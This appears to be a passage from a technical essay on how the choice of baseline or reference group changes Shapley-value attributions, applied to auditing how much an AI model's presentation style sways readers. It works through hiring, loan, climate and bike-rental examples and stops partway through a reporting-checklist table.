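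This idea transfers badly to messages. Suppose an auditor chose as the reference whichever presentation leaves the reader at 50%. In the running example, the actual message leaves the reader at 70%, so that choice alone would set the presentation effect at 20 points. The target prediction in *FRInGe* also largely fixes the total, but the method still has to work out how that total is divided among the pixels, which is what the user wants to know. A presentation effect is only a total, so choosing the reference by its result decides the answer in advance.

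### Toning a message down

Sarpong and Commey list both a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence as possible references. In the running example, cautious plain prose is such a paraphrase. It lacks the message's assurance, warmth and vivid wording, but keeps its full sentences and the order of its facts. The presentation effect of 12 points (70 − 58) measures only the contribution of what the rewriting removed, just as attribution against a blurred baseline measures only the contribution of the detail that the blur removed.

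The bare list removes more, and the reader's belief drops by another 8 points, from 58% to 50%. Those 8 points count as an effect of presentation if the reference is the bare list, but as an effect of content if it is cautious prose. Toning down also varies in degree, just as a blur varies in width. An auditor could make the message slightly more cautious or hedge every sentence, so two auditors who both ask for "cautious plain prose" may get different rewrites and different results.

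A maximum-distance reference would turn an assured message into a hesitant one. The presentation effect would probably be large, but hesitancy is also a style and may lower the reader's belief. The result would show how much the two styles differ in influence, but not how much of that difference comes from assurance.

An auditor could also imitate uniform noise by choosing each style trait at random. This might produce a condolence message with bullet points, legal phrasing and three exclamation marks, and a reader's response to it would be of little use in judging ordinary messages. Sampling whole styles from real messages written by people or assistants avoids most of these combinations, just as sampling real photographs avoids most unrealistic combinations of pixels.

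### The average style and the average over styles

Two references in the running example sound alike. The average style of current assistants is a single message with typical traits, and it leaves the reader at 69%. The average over four random styles is the mean of four results, as in expected gradients, and it is 63%.

One possible reason for the gap is that belief doesn't rise steadily with each trait. In the earlier example of saturation, a very assured tone raised belief no more than an ordinary assured one. Suppose a plain tone leaves the reader at 55% and both assured tones leave the reader at 70%. If half of all writers are plain and half are very assured, the average style is the ordinary assured tone, which gives 70%. But the reader's average belief across the two styles in use is 62.5%. A very assured message then has a presentation effect of 0 against the average style and 7.5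 points against the average over styles.

In this example, nobody writes in the average style. Some traits have no middle value. If half of all assistants answer in bullet points and half in paragraphs, no message is halfway between. Averaging over styles avoids this problem because it uses only styles that exist. It also shows what the reader would have believed, on average, if another writer from the group had presented the same facts.

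The gap between 69% and 63% could also come from how the styles are weighted. The four random styles left the reader at 40%, 55%, 72% and 85%, and the mean of 63% counts them equally. If they made up 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of assistants' messages, the weighted mean would be 69.3%. The presentation effect would then fall from 7 points to less than 1, even though the message and the reader's response to each style stayed the same.

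### Whose styles to average

Both averages need a group of writers, and choosing a different group means asking a different question. Chen and colleagues use a model that predicts whether someone will die within fifteen years to show how much the group can matter. When they compare a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex get much of the credit for the model's prediction. When they compare him with other older men, sex gets none and age gets less, while physical activity gets much more, because older people are usually less active. They recommend forming groups by traits that matter but that people can't change, such as age.

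Human experts are a sensible comparison group if an assistant is taking over work from doctors or financial advisers. The comparison then shows whether the assistant's style sways readers more than an expert's would in presenting the same facts. For the customer mentioned earlier, who is comparing products, current assistants are a better fit. Comparing a new release with the same company's earlier models can show whether it relies more on style than they did, but it can't show that the company's style is neutral, because the company designed both sides of the comparison.

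The advice to group by unchangeable traits has a rough counterpart for messages. A gas leak warning is urgent because of the situation, so an auditor might compare it only with other urgent warnings. Urgency would then get no credit, much as sex got none among older men. That is reasonable if the urgency is justified, but if assistants habitually exaggerate danger, the grouping would hide the exaggeration.

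The auditor therefore needs a reason for choosing the group and its weights that doesn't depend on the result. With a threshold of 5 points, the equal weights in the running example would lead to a finding of style-driven influence and the unequal weights would not, so an auditor who chose the weights after seeing the readers' beliefs could get either verdict.

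## Credit for correlated features in two hiring models

In the earlier example of rewriting a message one trait at a time, tone got 2 of the 20 points if it was changed first and 17 if second, while length got 3 if first and 18 if second. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each trait's points over all orders. Tone gets (2 + 17)/2 = 9.5 points and length gets (3 + 18)/2 = 10.5, which add up to the full 20.

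In general, write v(S) for the payoff when only the features in S are present. With two features, the credit for feature 1 is

½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The rule splits interactions equally. Tone alone adds 2 points and length alone adds 3. The other 15 points appear only when both are present, so each trait gets 7.5 of them. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) notes that, more generally, if an effect needs k features, each gets 1/k of it.

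Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list four properties that no other rule has in combination: the credits add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never adds anything gets none, and when games are added together, so are the credits. The term "players" comes from game theory. In the example Chen and colleagues use in their survey of Shapley algorithms, the players are a company's employees, and the profit depends on which of them come to work.

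A model that takes ten numbers won't run on nine, so somebody has to decide what it receives in place of an absent feature. The four properties that define the Shapley value don't settle that choice. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) conclude that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little for explaining models, because each way of filling in absent features produces a different Shapley value.

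### Two models for hiring movers

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much attributions depend on the values filled in for missing features, using an invented moving company that screens applicants by sex and lifting ability. The males-only model recommends every man and no women, while the both-traits model recommends only men who lift well. Each model outputs 1 for "hire" and 0 for "don't hire".

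| Male | Lifts well | Share of applicants | Males-only score | Both-traits score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Both models output 1 for the example applicant, a man who lifts well. Merrick and Taly explain each model's output with four attribution methods that all use the Shapley value and differ only in how they fill in absent features.

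| Method | Where the values of absent features come from | Males-only credit (male, lifting) | Both-traits credit (male, lifting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Applicants who share the known features (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | All applicants (marginal) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| QII | All applicants, drawing each feature separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | All possible values, equally weighted (uniform) | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

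SHAP's result for the males-only model is the strangest, because that model ignores lifting. With no features known, the average score is 0.9, since 90% of applicants are men. Once SHAP knows that the applicant is male, the average is 1. If it knows only that he lifts well, it averages over applicants who lift well, all of whom are men, so the average is again 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the score by 0.1, and the other adds nothing:

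male: ½ × (1 − 0.9) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.05

lifting: ½ × (1 − 0.9) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.05

KernelSHAP draws the applicant's sex from all applicants even when he is known to lift well. The average then stays at 0.9, so lifting gets 0 credit and being male gets the whole 0.1.

For the both-traits model, KernelSHAP starts from an average of 0.5. Knowing only that the applicant is male leaves the average at 0.5, because half of all applicants lift well. Knowing only that he lifts well raises it to 0.9, because 90% are men. With both known, the score is 1:

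male: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

lifting: ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

The model treats the two traits identically and the applicant has both, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit.

### The same results from single baselines

The reason for this gap is easier to see with one baseline at a time. The Shapley value for a group of baselines is the average of the values for the separate baselines, so KernelSHAP, QII and IME differ only in how they weight the baseline applicants. For the both-traits model, the credits and weights are:

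| Baseline applicant | Credit (male, lifting) | KernelSHAP weight | QII weight | IME weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who doesn't lift well | ½, ½ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman who lifts well | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man who doesn't lift well | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man who lifts well | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Under KernelSHAP, being male gets 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, and lifting gets 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. Being male gets so little because 90% of the baselines are also male, just as the killer whale's black skin got no credit when the baseline was a black image. An auditor who looked only at these scores might conclude that sex hardly matters to the model, even though the model would reject every woman, however well she lifts.

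IME gives the two traits equal credit, and Merrick and Taly consider its results intuitively correct for both hiring models. But IME weights all possible baselines equally, so most of the weight can fall on baselines that hardly ever occur. In the same paper, Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. That person has no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. Nearly every baseline drawn uniformly has some capital gains, so almost all the credit goes to that feature.

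SHAP has no such table of weights, because the way it fills in absent features depends on which features are present. Users may not realise that they can choose between conditional and marginal filling. According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers who introduced SHAP defined it with conditional filling but suggested marginal filling in practice because it is easier to compute.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

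SHAP's equal split for the males-only model satisfies all four of Shapley's properties. The model doesn't use lifting, but lifting still contributes in SHAP's game because knowing about it raises the average score from 0.9 to 1. Merrick and Taly object that the split hides discrimination, since it makes the model appear to rely equally on sex and lifting when it relies only on sex.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict how the disease would progress from ten features, but the trained model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional filling still gave credit to the other seven, while a single baseline gave each of them exactly 0.

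Some of that credit may come from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the averages. To find the average prediction for patients with a given body mass index, they used only patients with exactly that value. If a patient shares no values with any other patient, knowing any one feature narrows the data to that patient alone. The feature that comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. They also tried counting patients with similar values as matches, but the credits then changed with the definition of "similar".

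Olsen and Christensen instead estimate the averages with TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. Better estimates can't solve the whole problem, though, because lifting still gets half the credit in the hiring example, where the probabilities are exact.

Some people defend conditional filling. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over indirect influence, in which one side wants to credit a feature the model doesn't use if it helps predict the features the model does use. Crediting such features could reveal that a lender's model depends on a protected trait through a stand-in, even if the lender removed the trait itself.

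Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by credit, then set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from marginal filling, so these rankings would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

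Conditional filling did better in their test on genes. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional filling shared the credit among correlated genes and found more of the 40. But marginal filling also shares the credit when the model is trained to spread its weight over correlated genes, so a researcher can get part of this benefit by changing the model.

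Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects this division of labour and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* also considers it undesirable to credit stand-ins that the model doesn't use. The dispute is still open in 2026, since Olsen and Christensen describe conditional filling as standard. The gene example is a good argument for conditional filling when someone is using the model only to learn about the world. But conditional filling is a poor guide to what a model does with its inputs, which someone checking for discrimination usually needs to know.

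Marginal filling has a drawback too, because it can give the model combinations of features that never occur in the data. KernelSHAP's average of 0.9 for an applicant known to lift well includes the score of a woman who lifts well, though the data contain no such woman. A complicated model might behave erratically on such an input. But testing for sex discrimination requires that combination here, because it differs from the applicant only in sex.

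Conditional and random filling can both fail on text. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) explains why a language model classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both methods often gave inaccurate estimates of the importance of "plot" and "but", partly because the replacement words themselves affect the prediction. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%. With "practice" as the filler, "plot" therefore appears to make the review more positive.

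### Evidence and tone in place of sex and lifting

The hiring table can also describe messages if "male" means that a message gives evidence and "lifts well" means that it has an assured tone. Then 50% of messages have both, 40% give evidence in a plain tone, 10% have neither, and none has an assured tone without evidence. A score of 1 stands for a 20-point rise in the reader's belief. All these numbers are invented.

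The males-only model corresponds to a reader who responds only to evidence. An assured message with evidence raises this reader's belief by 20 points, compared with an average of 18 over all messages. Conditional filling splits the 2-point difference equally between evidence and tone. Tone gets credit despite having no effect on this reader because an assured tone occurs only with evidence in these messages. Marginal filling gives both points to evidence.

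An auditor who used conditional filling here would conclude that an assured tone causes belief, when it only indicates that the message gives evidence. If assured messages have always given evidence, real readers might start to trust the tone itself. The tone would then affect their beliefs, and this model would no longer describe them. A researcher can't tell from ordinary messages which kind of reader someone is, because none of those messages has an assured tone but no evidence. The researcher would have to write such a message and test it.

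The both-traits model becomes a reader whose belief rises only if the message has both evidence and an assured tone. With a single reference message, the credit for the 20-point rise can go entirely to either one:

| Reference message | Credit to evidence | Credit to tone |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, plain tone | 10 points | 10 points |
| Evidence, plain tone | 0 points | 20 points |
| No evidence, assured tone | 20 points | 0 points |

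When the reference has neither the tone nor the evidence, adding one alone changes nothing, and whichever is added second gets all 20 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 10 on average. If the reference already has one of them, the other gets all 20 points. This works like the earlier example of multiplying two numbers, and the total is again the same in every row.

### Who gets the credit for an interaction?

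The presentation counterfactual changes only the presentation, so its reference always has the same content, as in "evidence, plain tone". For the reader who needs both content and style, it assigns the whole interaction to style.

The same happens when each part also has some effect alone. In the running example, the reader starts at 40%, reaches 50% after a bare list of the facts and 70% after the actual message. Suppose that a message in the same style but without the facts would have left the reader at 45%. If the starting belief stands for a message with neither the facts nor the style, presentation alone adds 5 points, content alone adds 10, and the remaining 15 appear only when they occur together. The presentation effect is

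70 − 50 = 5 + 15 = 20 points

The Shapley value would give presentation 12.5 points (5 + 7.5). An auditor who measured the style without the facts would find only 5 points, which is below the 10-point threshold for style-driven influence.

The main argument for keeping the content fixed is that people can change the style alone, as when a company tells its assistant to give the same facts more plainly. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* similarly defines its effects by imagining that someone tells writers to be polite or not, because a person could really give that instruction. The reverse comparison keeps the style and changes the content, so the auditor would also have to choose the replacement content, which could be weaker evidence, irrelevant facts or next to nothing. If the question is how much less strongly this reader would have believed the claim had the same facts come as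 a bare list, 20 points is the correct answer.

Reading the 20 points as presentation's share of the 30-point change is a mistake, because the same method gives content an effect of 70 − 45 = 25 points, and the two effects add up to 45. The earlier table gave presentation two-thirds of the change only because it counted the interaction once, as part of presentation's effect, and credited content with the rest.

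Assigning the whole interaction to style can also make good explanation look suspicious. Suppose a statistical argument is too hard to follow without a clear layout, and the layout would persuade nobody without the argument. An assured tone that makes weak evidence look strong could produce an interaction of the same size. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could repeat the comparison with stronger and weaker evidence. If the presentation adds much more persuasive force when the evidence is strong, it probably helps readers judge the reasons. There is more cause for concern if it adds the same amount in both cases.

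An equal split isn't obviously fairer. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls it biased, using the model x₁x₂² + x₃ with all three features going from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives x₁ and x₂ half of their interaction each, whereas the paper gives x₂ ⅔ and x₁ ⅓ because x₂ is squared. But the paper's shares come from moving all the features together along a straight line, which is also a choice, and there is no such line between two messages.

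Auditors can avoid choosing a split by reporting 5 points for presentation alone, 10 for content alone and 15 for the combination. This takes more work than measuring the presentation effect, because they must measure what the reader believes after a message with the style but without the facts.

### Natural and isolated effects of language

Researchers who study text face the same problem with traits that usually occur together. *Text-Transport* estimates the natural effect of an attribute, which compares texts with and without it and lets the rest of the text differ as it usually does. Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect, which keeps the distribution of the rest of the text the same in both groups.

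In the invented example, assured messages raise belief by 20 points for the reader who responds only to evidence. Plain ones raise it by 16 on average, because four-fifths of them give evidence. The natural effect of an assured tone is therefore 4 points, but its isolated effect is 0 because this reader ignores tone. For the reader who needs both evidence and an assured tone, the natural effect is 20 points. The isolated effect is 18 points when averaged over all messages, 90% of which give evidence, and 20 when averaged over only the assured ones.

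Lin and colleagues offer both of these averages. Computing the average over all messages requires estimating the effect of an assured tone on messages without evidence, but this collection has no assured messages without evidence. It therefore fails the condition statisticians call overlap, which requires each kind of surrounding text to occur both with and without the attribute. The average over assured messages requires only plain messages that are otherwise similar, and the collection has these. This average is also closer to the presentation counterfactual, because it leaves the evidence in the assured messages unchanged.

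Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that a social media company choosing posts for a news feed can use the natural effect, since it only needs to know that posts with some feature get more engagement. They say an author revising a particular message needs the effect of the feature itself. An auditor of an assistant's tone also needs the effect of the feature itself, because a natural effect could attribute the effect of the evidence to the tone.

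### Testing for what the comparison leaves out

To isolate one attribute, a researcher has to account for everything else in the text, and no list of "everything else" is complete. Lin and colleagues replace it with an approximation, such as counts of word categories or a language model's numerical encoding. If the approximation misses something that affects readers and tends to accompany the attribute, the estimate will be wrong. They limit how wrong it can be:

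size of the error ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ measures how badly the approximation predicts readers' responses, and ν is large when overlap is poor. C_Y is how much the missing information could add to the predicted responses, and C_D is how much it could add to the weights that make the two groups of texts comparable. The researcher has to choose both values. Dividing the estimated effect by σ × ν gives a robustness value. As long as C_Y × C_D is smaller than this value, the missing information can't turn a positive effect negative.

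A more detailed approximation usually lowers σ but can raise ν. A more precise description of a text makes it easier to guess whether the text has the attribute, and leaves fewer comparable texts without the attribute. In a test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten word categories, so they knew the true effects. When they raised the number of other categories in the approximation from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects and the robustness values rose, even though overlap got worse.

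They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide and semaglutide, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. The attribute was the drug the writer took, and the outcome was whether the writer lost more than 5% of their body weight. To find realistic values for C_Y and C_D, they removed information and measured the loss in explanatory power. In one version they left out a category of words, such as those about exercise. In a harsher version they masked the drug, the body weight and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Even if the approximation left out information as important as the masked words, tirzepatide would still have come out as the more effective drug, as it did in the trial.

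This is reassuring about omissions, but chance could still explain the results because all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. The test also covers only omissions no larger than those the researchers tried.

Tierney and colleagues are more sceptical of approximations by language models. They built 100 test datasets from texts by real people, in which respectful wording distorted the apparent effect of intellectual humility (admitting uncertainty and respecting other views). Two methods based on language models failed to recover the true effect, but a simpler method using word counts and weighting succeeded. Tierney and colleagues think the language models' encodings had captured humility itself, which left few humble texts that looked comparable to non-humble ones.

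They create the comparable texts instead. Some participants wrote political arguments, others edited them to add or remove humility without changing anything else, and a third group rated the results. After discarding the edits that changed humility in the wrong direction, they had about 6,200 ratings of 1,682 texts. On five-point scales, humble wording made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive, but also 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive to the rater.

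This design solves the overlap problem, because every text has a counterpart. It still depends on the editors being able to change only the tone. In a published example, an editor changed the claim that guns "are weapons of murder" to "can be". The edit makes the tone humbler but also weakens the claim, so some of the lost persuasiveness may come from the change in content.

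## Choosing a reference group for a rejected loan application

Merrick and Taly make a good case that choosing a baseline is part of asking the question, so the choice need not be arbitrary, even though changing the baseline can move credit from one feature to another. They draw on work by psychologists who argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Suppose grading software gives a student's assignment a B+. The student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so comparing it with assignments that got an A− would be more helpful than comparing it with the whole class.

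*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives an example from climate science. A network takes a temperature map from one simulation of a year and estimates the world's average temperature for that year across many simulations. For 2022 it estimated 15.4°C. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the network's output is almost 0°C, so the attribution scores explain why the estimate was 15.4°C rather than 0°C. Most of the credit went to a broad band on either side of the equator. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the output is 14.1°C, and the scores explain why 2022 was 1.3°C warmer. The Himalayas got a lot of credit with this baseline but little with the map of zeros.

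Mamalakis and colleagues also used the simulated map for 2025 as a baseline. It contained a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. The El Niño region got no noticeable credit even though the two maps differed there. This suggests the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations, which would be hard to find out without a baseline that contains one.

### Rejected in comparison with whom?

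Merrick and Taly turn this idea into a three-step procedure called "formulate, approximate, explain". The user formulates a question that names a reference group, such as why an applicant got a worse score than the applicants a lender accepted. A computer then draws references from that group and approximates the Shapley values against each one separately. To explain the result, the user checks whether the mean represents these values fairly and, if it does, usually reports that. The procedure works because, as in the hiring example, the attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against its members.

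Merrick and Taly tried this on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lender. The model uses five features to estimate the risk that a borrower will default on a three-year loan. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, above the cut-off they assumed. A positive score in the table means the feature raised the estimated risk.

| Feature | Credit against all applicants | Credit against accepted applicants |
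|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| *Average risk in the group* | *0.14* | *0.05* |

The number of recently opened accounts matters most in both columns. Credit score, income and debt together account for 0.07 of the 0.23 difference in risk, or about 30%, in the comparison with accepted applicants. An applicant who saw only the comparison with all applicants would conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the rejection.

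The averaging result explains how the debt ratio can get 0.00 in one column and 0.03 in the other. Accepted applicants make up 20% of the whole group in Merrick and Taly's results. For the overall average to be about zero, the comparisons with the other 80% must average slightly below zero:

0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × (−0.0075) = 0

This applicant's debt ratio looks slightly better than those of other rejected applicants but worse than those of accepted ones. Someone who has just been refused a loan presumably cares about the comparison with accepted applicants.

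Even this clearly worded question doesn't fully specify the reference group, which depends on the cut-off for acceptance. Merrick and Taly describe a threshold that accepts 15% of applications, but their results give the accepted group as 20%. A stricter cut-off would leave only safer borrowers in the group and so widen the gap that the scores explain.

Mamalakis and colleagues think such choices matter less when a model sorts inputs into classes, because the classes already supply the alternative. They recommend a single neutral baseline in that case. The loan example gives some reason to doubt this, because although acceptance is the obvious alternative to rejection, the analyst still has to decide which accepted applicants to compare against.

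### Features the applicant can't change

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant can't change. For example, a rejected applicant may be able to finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation includes only features the applicant could act on. They acknowledge that this gives people more work, because they must choose the baseline and keep it in mind when they read the scores. Where no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over randomly drawn ones.

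*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) combines this kind of matching with a comparison group of successful applicants. In its example, a model trained on German credit data gives an imaginary home buyer called Ruth a 0.73 probability of success, just below the cut-off of 0.74. The average for all applicants is 0.70. Against that average, Ruth's attribution scores would add up to +0.03 and explain why her application did slightly better than average, which doesn't help a rejected applicant.

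Watson therefore compared Ruth with successful applicants who had similar demographic characteristics. In log-odds, the attribution was −0.115 for the loan's length and +0.061 for its size. Ruth had asked for a repayment period about twice the group's average, so a shorter loan might be enough to win approval. Gender and marital status got 0, as they should after matching. But age got −0.168, a bigger penalty than the loan's length, apparently because the match on age was only approximate. Watson's advice to Ruth focuses on the loan's length and doesn't address the age penalty.

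Matching the reference group to the applicant on age also hides any penalty the model applies for age, because age then always gets a score of zero. Matching on age suits an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not a regulator investigating age discrimination.

### Three bike rentals for the hour of the day

A well-chosen group can still produce a misleading average. Merrick and Taly show this with a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. For 9 pm on a day in May, the model predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average of 151 over all hours in the data. The attribution credited temperature with 47 rentals and the hour with only 3.

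The hour's average attribution was only 3, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the single comparisons, because the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly used an algorithm to sort the references into five clusters with similar attributions. Against a cluster of quiet hours, which averaged 28 rentals, 9 pm had an attribution of +140. Against the busiest cluster, which averaged 375 rentals, it had −247. This makes sense if 9 pm is much busier than the middle of the night and much quieter than rush hour. Anyone who saw only the average would think the time of day hardly affects how many people rent bikes.

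The number of references is another source of trouble. With 100 references drawn at random, the hour's average came out at −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. That isn't enough to tell whether the average is positive or negative. Merrick and Taly can calculate this interval because the attribution is an ordinary mean of single comparisons:

mean ± 1.96 × s/√N

Here N is the number of references and s is the standard deviation of the single-comparison scores. Solving for s from the interval gives about 130 rentals. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many references. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. Merrick and Taly also note that the official KernelSHAP software warns users who choose more than 100 references, so some users may well be settling for samples that are too small.

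Using more references makes the mean more certain, but it doesn't make the individual comparisons more alike. Even a precisely estimated mean score of 3 rentals is a poor summary of scores that include +140 and −247.

The four random styles in the running example have both problems. Their presentation effects are +30, +15, −2 and −15 points, with a mean of 7. If the four styles are a sample from some larger group, Merrick and Taly's formula gives an interval from −12 to 26 points for the mean effect, which is too narrow because the formula isn't reliable for so few draws. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, an auditor would need about 165 styles to show that the average effect was below the 10-point threshold.

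An average of 7 points, however precise, would describe none of the four comparisons. The auditor could instead report that the effect reached the threshold against two of the four styles, and say what those two had in common. If both were dry and the other two were emotional, "more persuasive than dry styles and less persuasive than emotional ones" would be far more informative than "7 points". Clustering can help find such patterns in larger samples, though the number of clusters is also a choice, and Merrick and Taly picked five arbitrarily.

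### Whose question about a message?

A user, a regulator and a developer may each want to compare an AI message with a different reference presentation. The table uses the reader from the running example, who is 70% confident in the claim after reading the actual message. The confidence levels for the adviser and the previous model are invented for this table.

| Who asks | Reference presentation of the same facts | Belief under the reference | Presentation effect | Style-driven influence (threshold: 10 points)? |
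|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Cautious plain prose | 58% | 12 points | Yes |
| Regulator | A human adviser's version | 61% | 9 points | No |
| Developer | The previous model's version | 74% | −4 points | No |

These results don't conflict, since the message can be more persuasive than plain prose and less persuasive than the previous model's version. A problem arises only when an audit has to reach a single verdict, because somebody must then decide whose question the verdict should answer.

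The loan applicant has an obvious claim to choose the question, since the decision is about them and they need the explanation to respond. With an AI message, the user, the regulator and the developer all have some claim, and the developer also has a commercial interest in a low number. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes similarly varied needs in weather and climate science. A farmer deciding when to plant may want an explanation of one forecast, while a government setting water policy may need to know how the model behaves in general. The paper recommends settling the question before choosing a method, but this doesn't help much when people disagree about the question.

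Watson accepts that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why, and applies this even to two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical measurements and the same high predicted risk that their diabetes will get worse. Bert doesn't want to give up bread and pasta, and Ernie doesn't want to give up meat. Watson explains the same prediction to each of them with a different reference group. Body mass index gets 95 points for Bert and 43 for Ernie, while blood pressure gets 29 for Bert and 67 for Ernie. Bert's scores favour a low-fat diet, which is slightly better for losing weight, and Ernie's favour a low-carbohydrate diet, which also lowers blood pressure. Each patient's explanation therefore supports the diet he already preferred.

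This could be sensible as medical advice, because a diet only works if the patient keeps to it. But it would be a serious problem in an audit, where a company could pick its reference the way Watson picks one for Bert.

Watson gives three replies to the objection that people will search for whichever group gives them the result they want: the group they need may be empty, a very small group will give unstable results that shouldn't survive a statistical test, and people who have to state their choices openly will find it harder to cheat. The first two replies don't apply to a company that compares its assistant with the previous model, since it can generate as many reference messages as it likes. Openness is more useful, but only if the people who object to a reference can get it changed.

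So Merrick and Taly's reply works when someone has the authority to set the question, such as a regulator who names the reference group before the audit begins. If nobody has that authority, the choice of reference group is still arbitrary, and people make it when they choose the question.

### What stays the same under every reference

Some conclusions hold whoever chooses the reference. If a feature never affects a model's output, it gets a Shapley value of zero. Changing the feature from the reference's value to the input's value makes no difference at any step, so every contribution is zero and so is their average. Merrick and Taly prove this for every reference distribution, as long as the values for absent features don't depend on which features are present. (Conditional filling breaks this condition, which is how lifting ability got credit from a model that ignored it.)

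A feature can score zero even when the network uses it. The killer whale's black skin got a score of zero against a black baseline whether or not the network used it.

For messages, the counterpart is a reader whose belief doesn't depend on how a message presents some content. For that reader, the presentation effect is zero against every reference. So a nonzero effect against even one reference shows that presentation matters to a reader, assuming the measurement is accurate. The 12-point effect against cautious prose is enough to show this, and the 1-point effect against the average assistant style doesn't contradict it.

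The difference between two presentations of the same content doesn't depend on the reference either. Call the presentations p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one presentation effect from the other gives

[Y(c, p₁) − Y(c, p₀)] − [Y(c, p₂) − Y(c, p₀)] = Y(c, p₁) − Y(c, p₂)

The reference p₀ cancels out when two messages are compared against the same reference. Suppose the developer drafts a calmer version of the message, and it leaves the reader's belief at 64%. The original and the calmer version have effects of 12 and 6 points against cautious prose, 9 and 3 against the human adviser, and −4 and −10 against the previous model. The calmer version is 6 points less persuasive every time. The difference is also 6 points with a reference distribution, because the auditor subtracts the same average from both beliefs.

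This lets an auditor compare two presentations as wholes without choosing a third, but usually not trait by trait. A linear model is an exception. A feature with weight wᵢ gets the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so if a second input has the value zᵢ, the two scores differ by wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ), which doesn't depend on the baseline. In the earlier model that multiplies two numbers, the difference for each feature does depend on the baseline. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), the scores differ by ½ for each feature against the baseline (0, 0). Against the baseline (1, 0), they differ by 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The total difference is 1 in both cases.

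The cancellation also requires the same reader, the same content and the same p₀ on both sides. If an auditor tones down each message separately and uses the toned-down versions as references, those versions may leave the reader with different beliefs, which wouldn't cancel. If two assistants each write their own answer to a question, the content will normally differ. Ranking the assistants by how much people believe or like their answers would then mix differences in style with differences in content.

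Most of what an auditor would want to report does depend on the reference. In the table above, the presentation effect changes sign, from 12 points to −4. As a share of the reader's 30-point change of mind, it goes from 40% to −13%, and a negative share isn't meaningful. The verdict on style-driven influence also changes from yes to no. A rule that limits presentation effects to 10 points is therefore incomplete until it specifies a reference. For example, the rule could allow an assistant's message to be at most 10 points more persuasive than a human adviser's version of the same facts, though someone would still have to find an adviser to apply it.

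### The 2026 reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that every study using attribution scores should report. Their example report, on a credit risk model, shows that the items take up little space.

| What to report | Example for a credit-risk model |
|---|---|
| The model and the output to explain | A model made of decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
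| The features, and any grouping or rescaling | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| The baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 references from the training data |
| How the method fills in absent features | Marginal filling |
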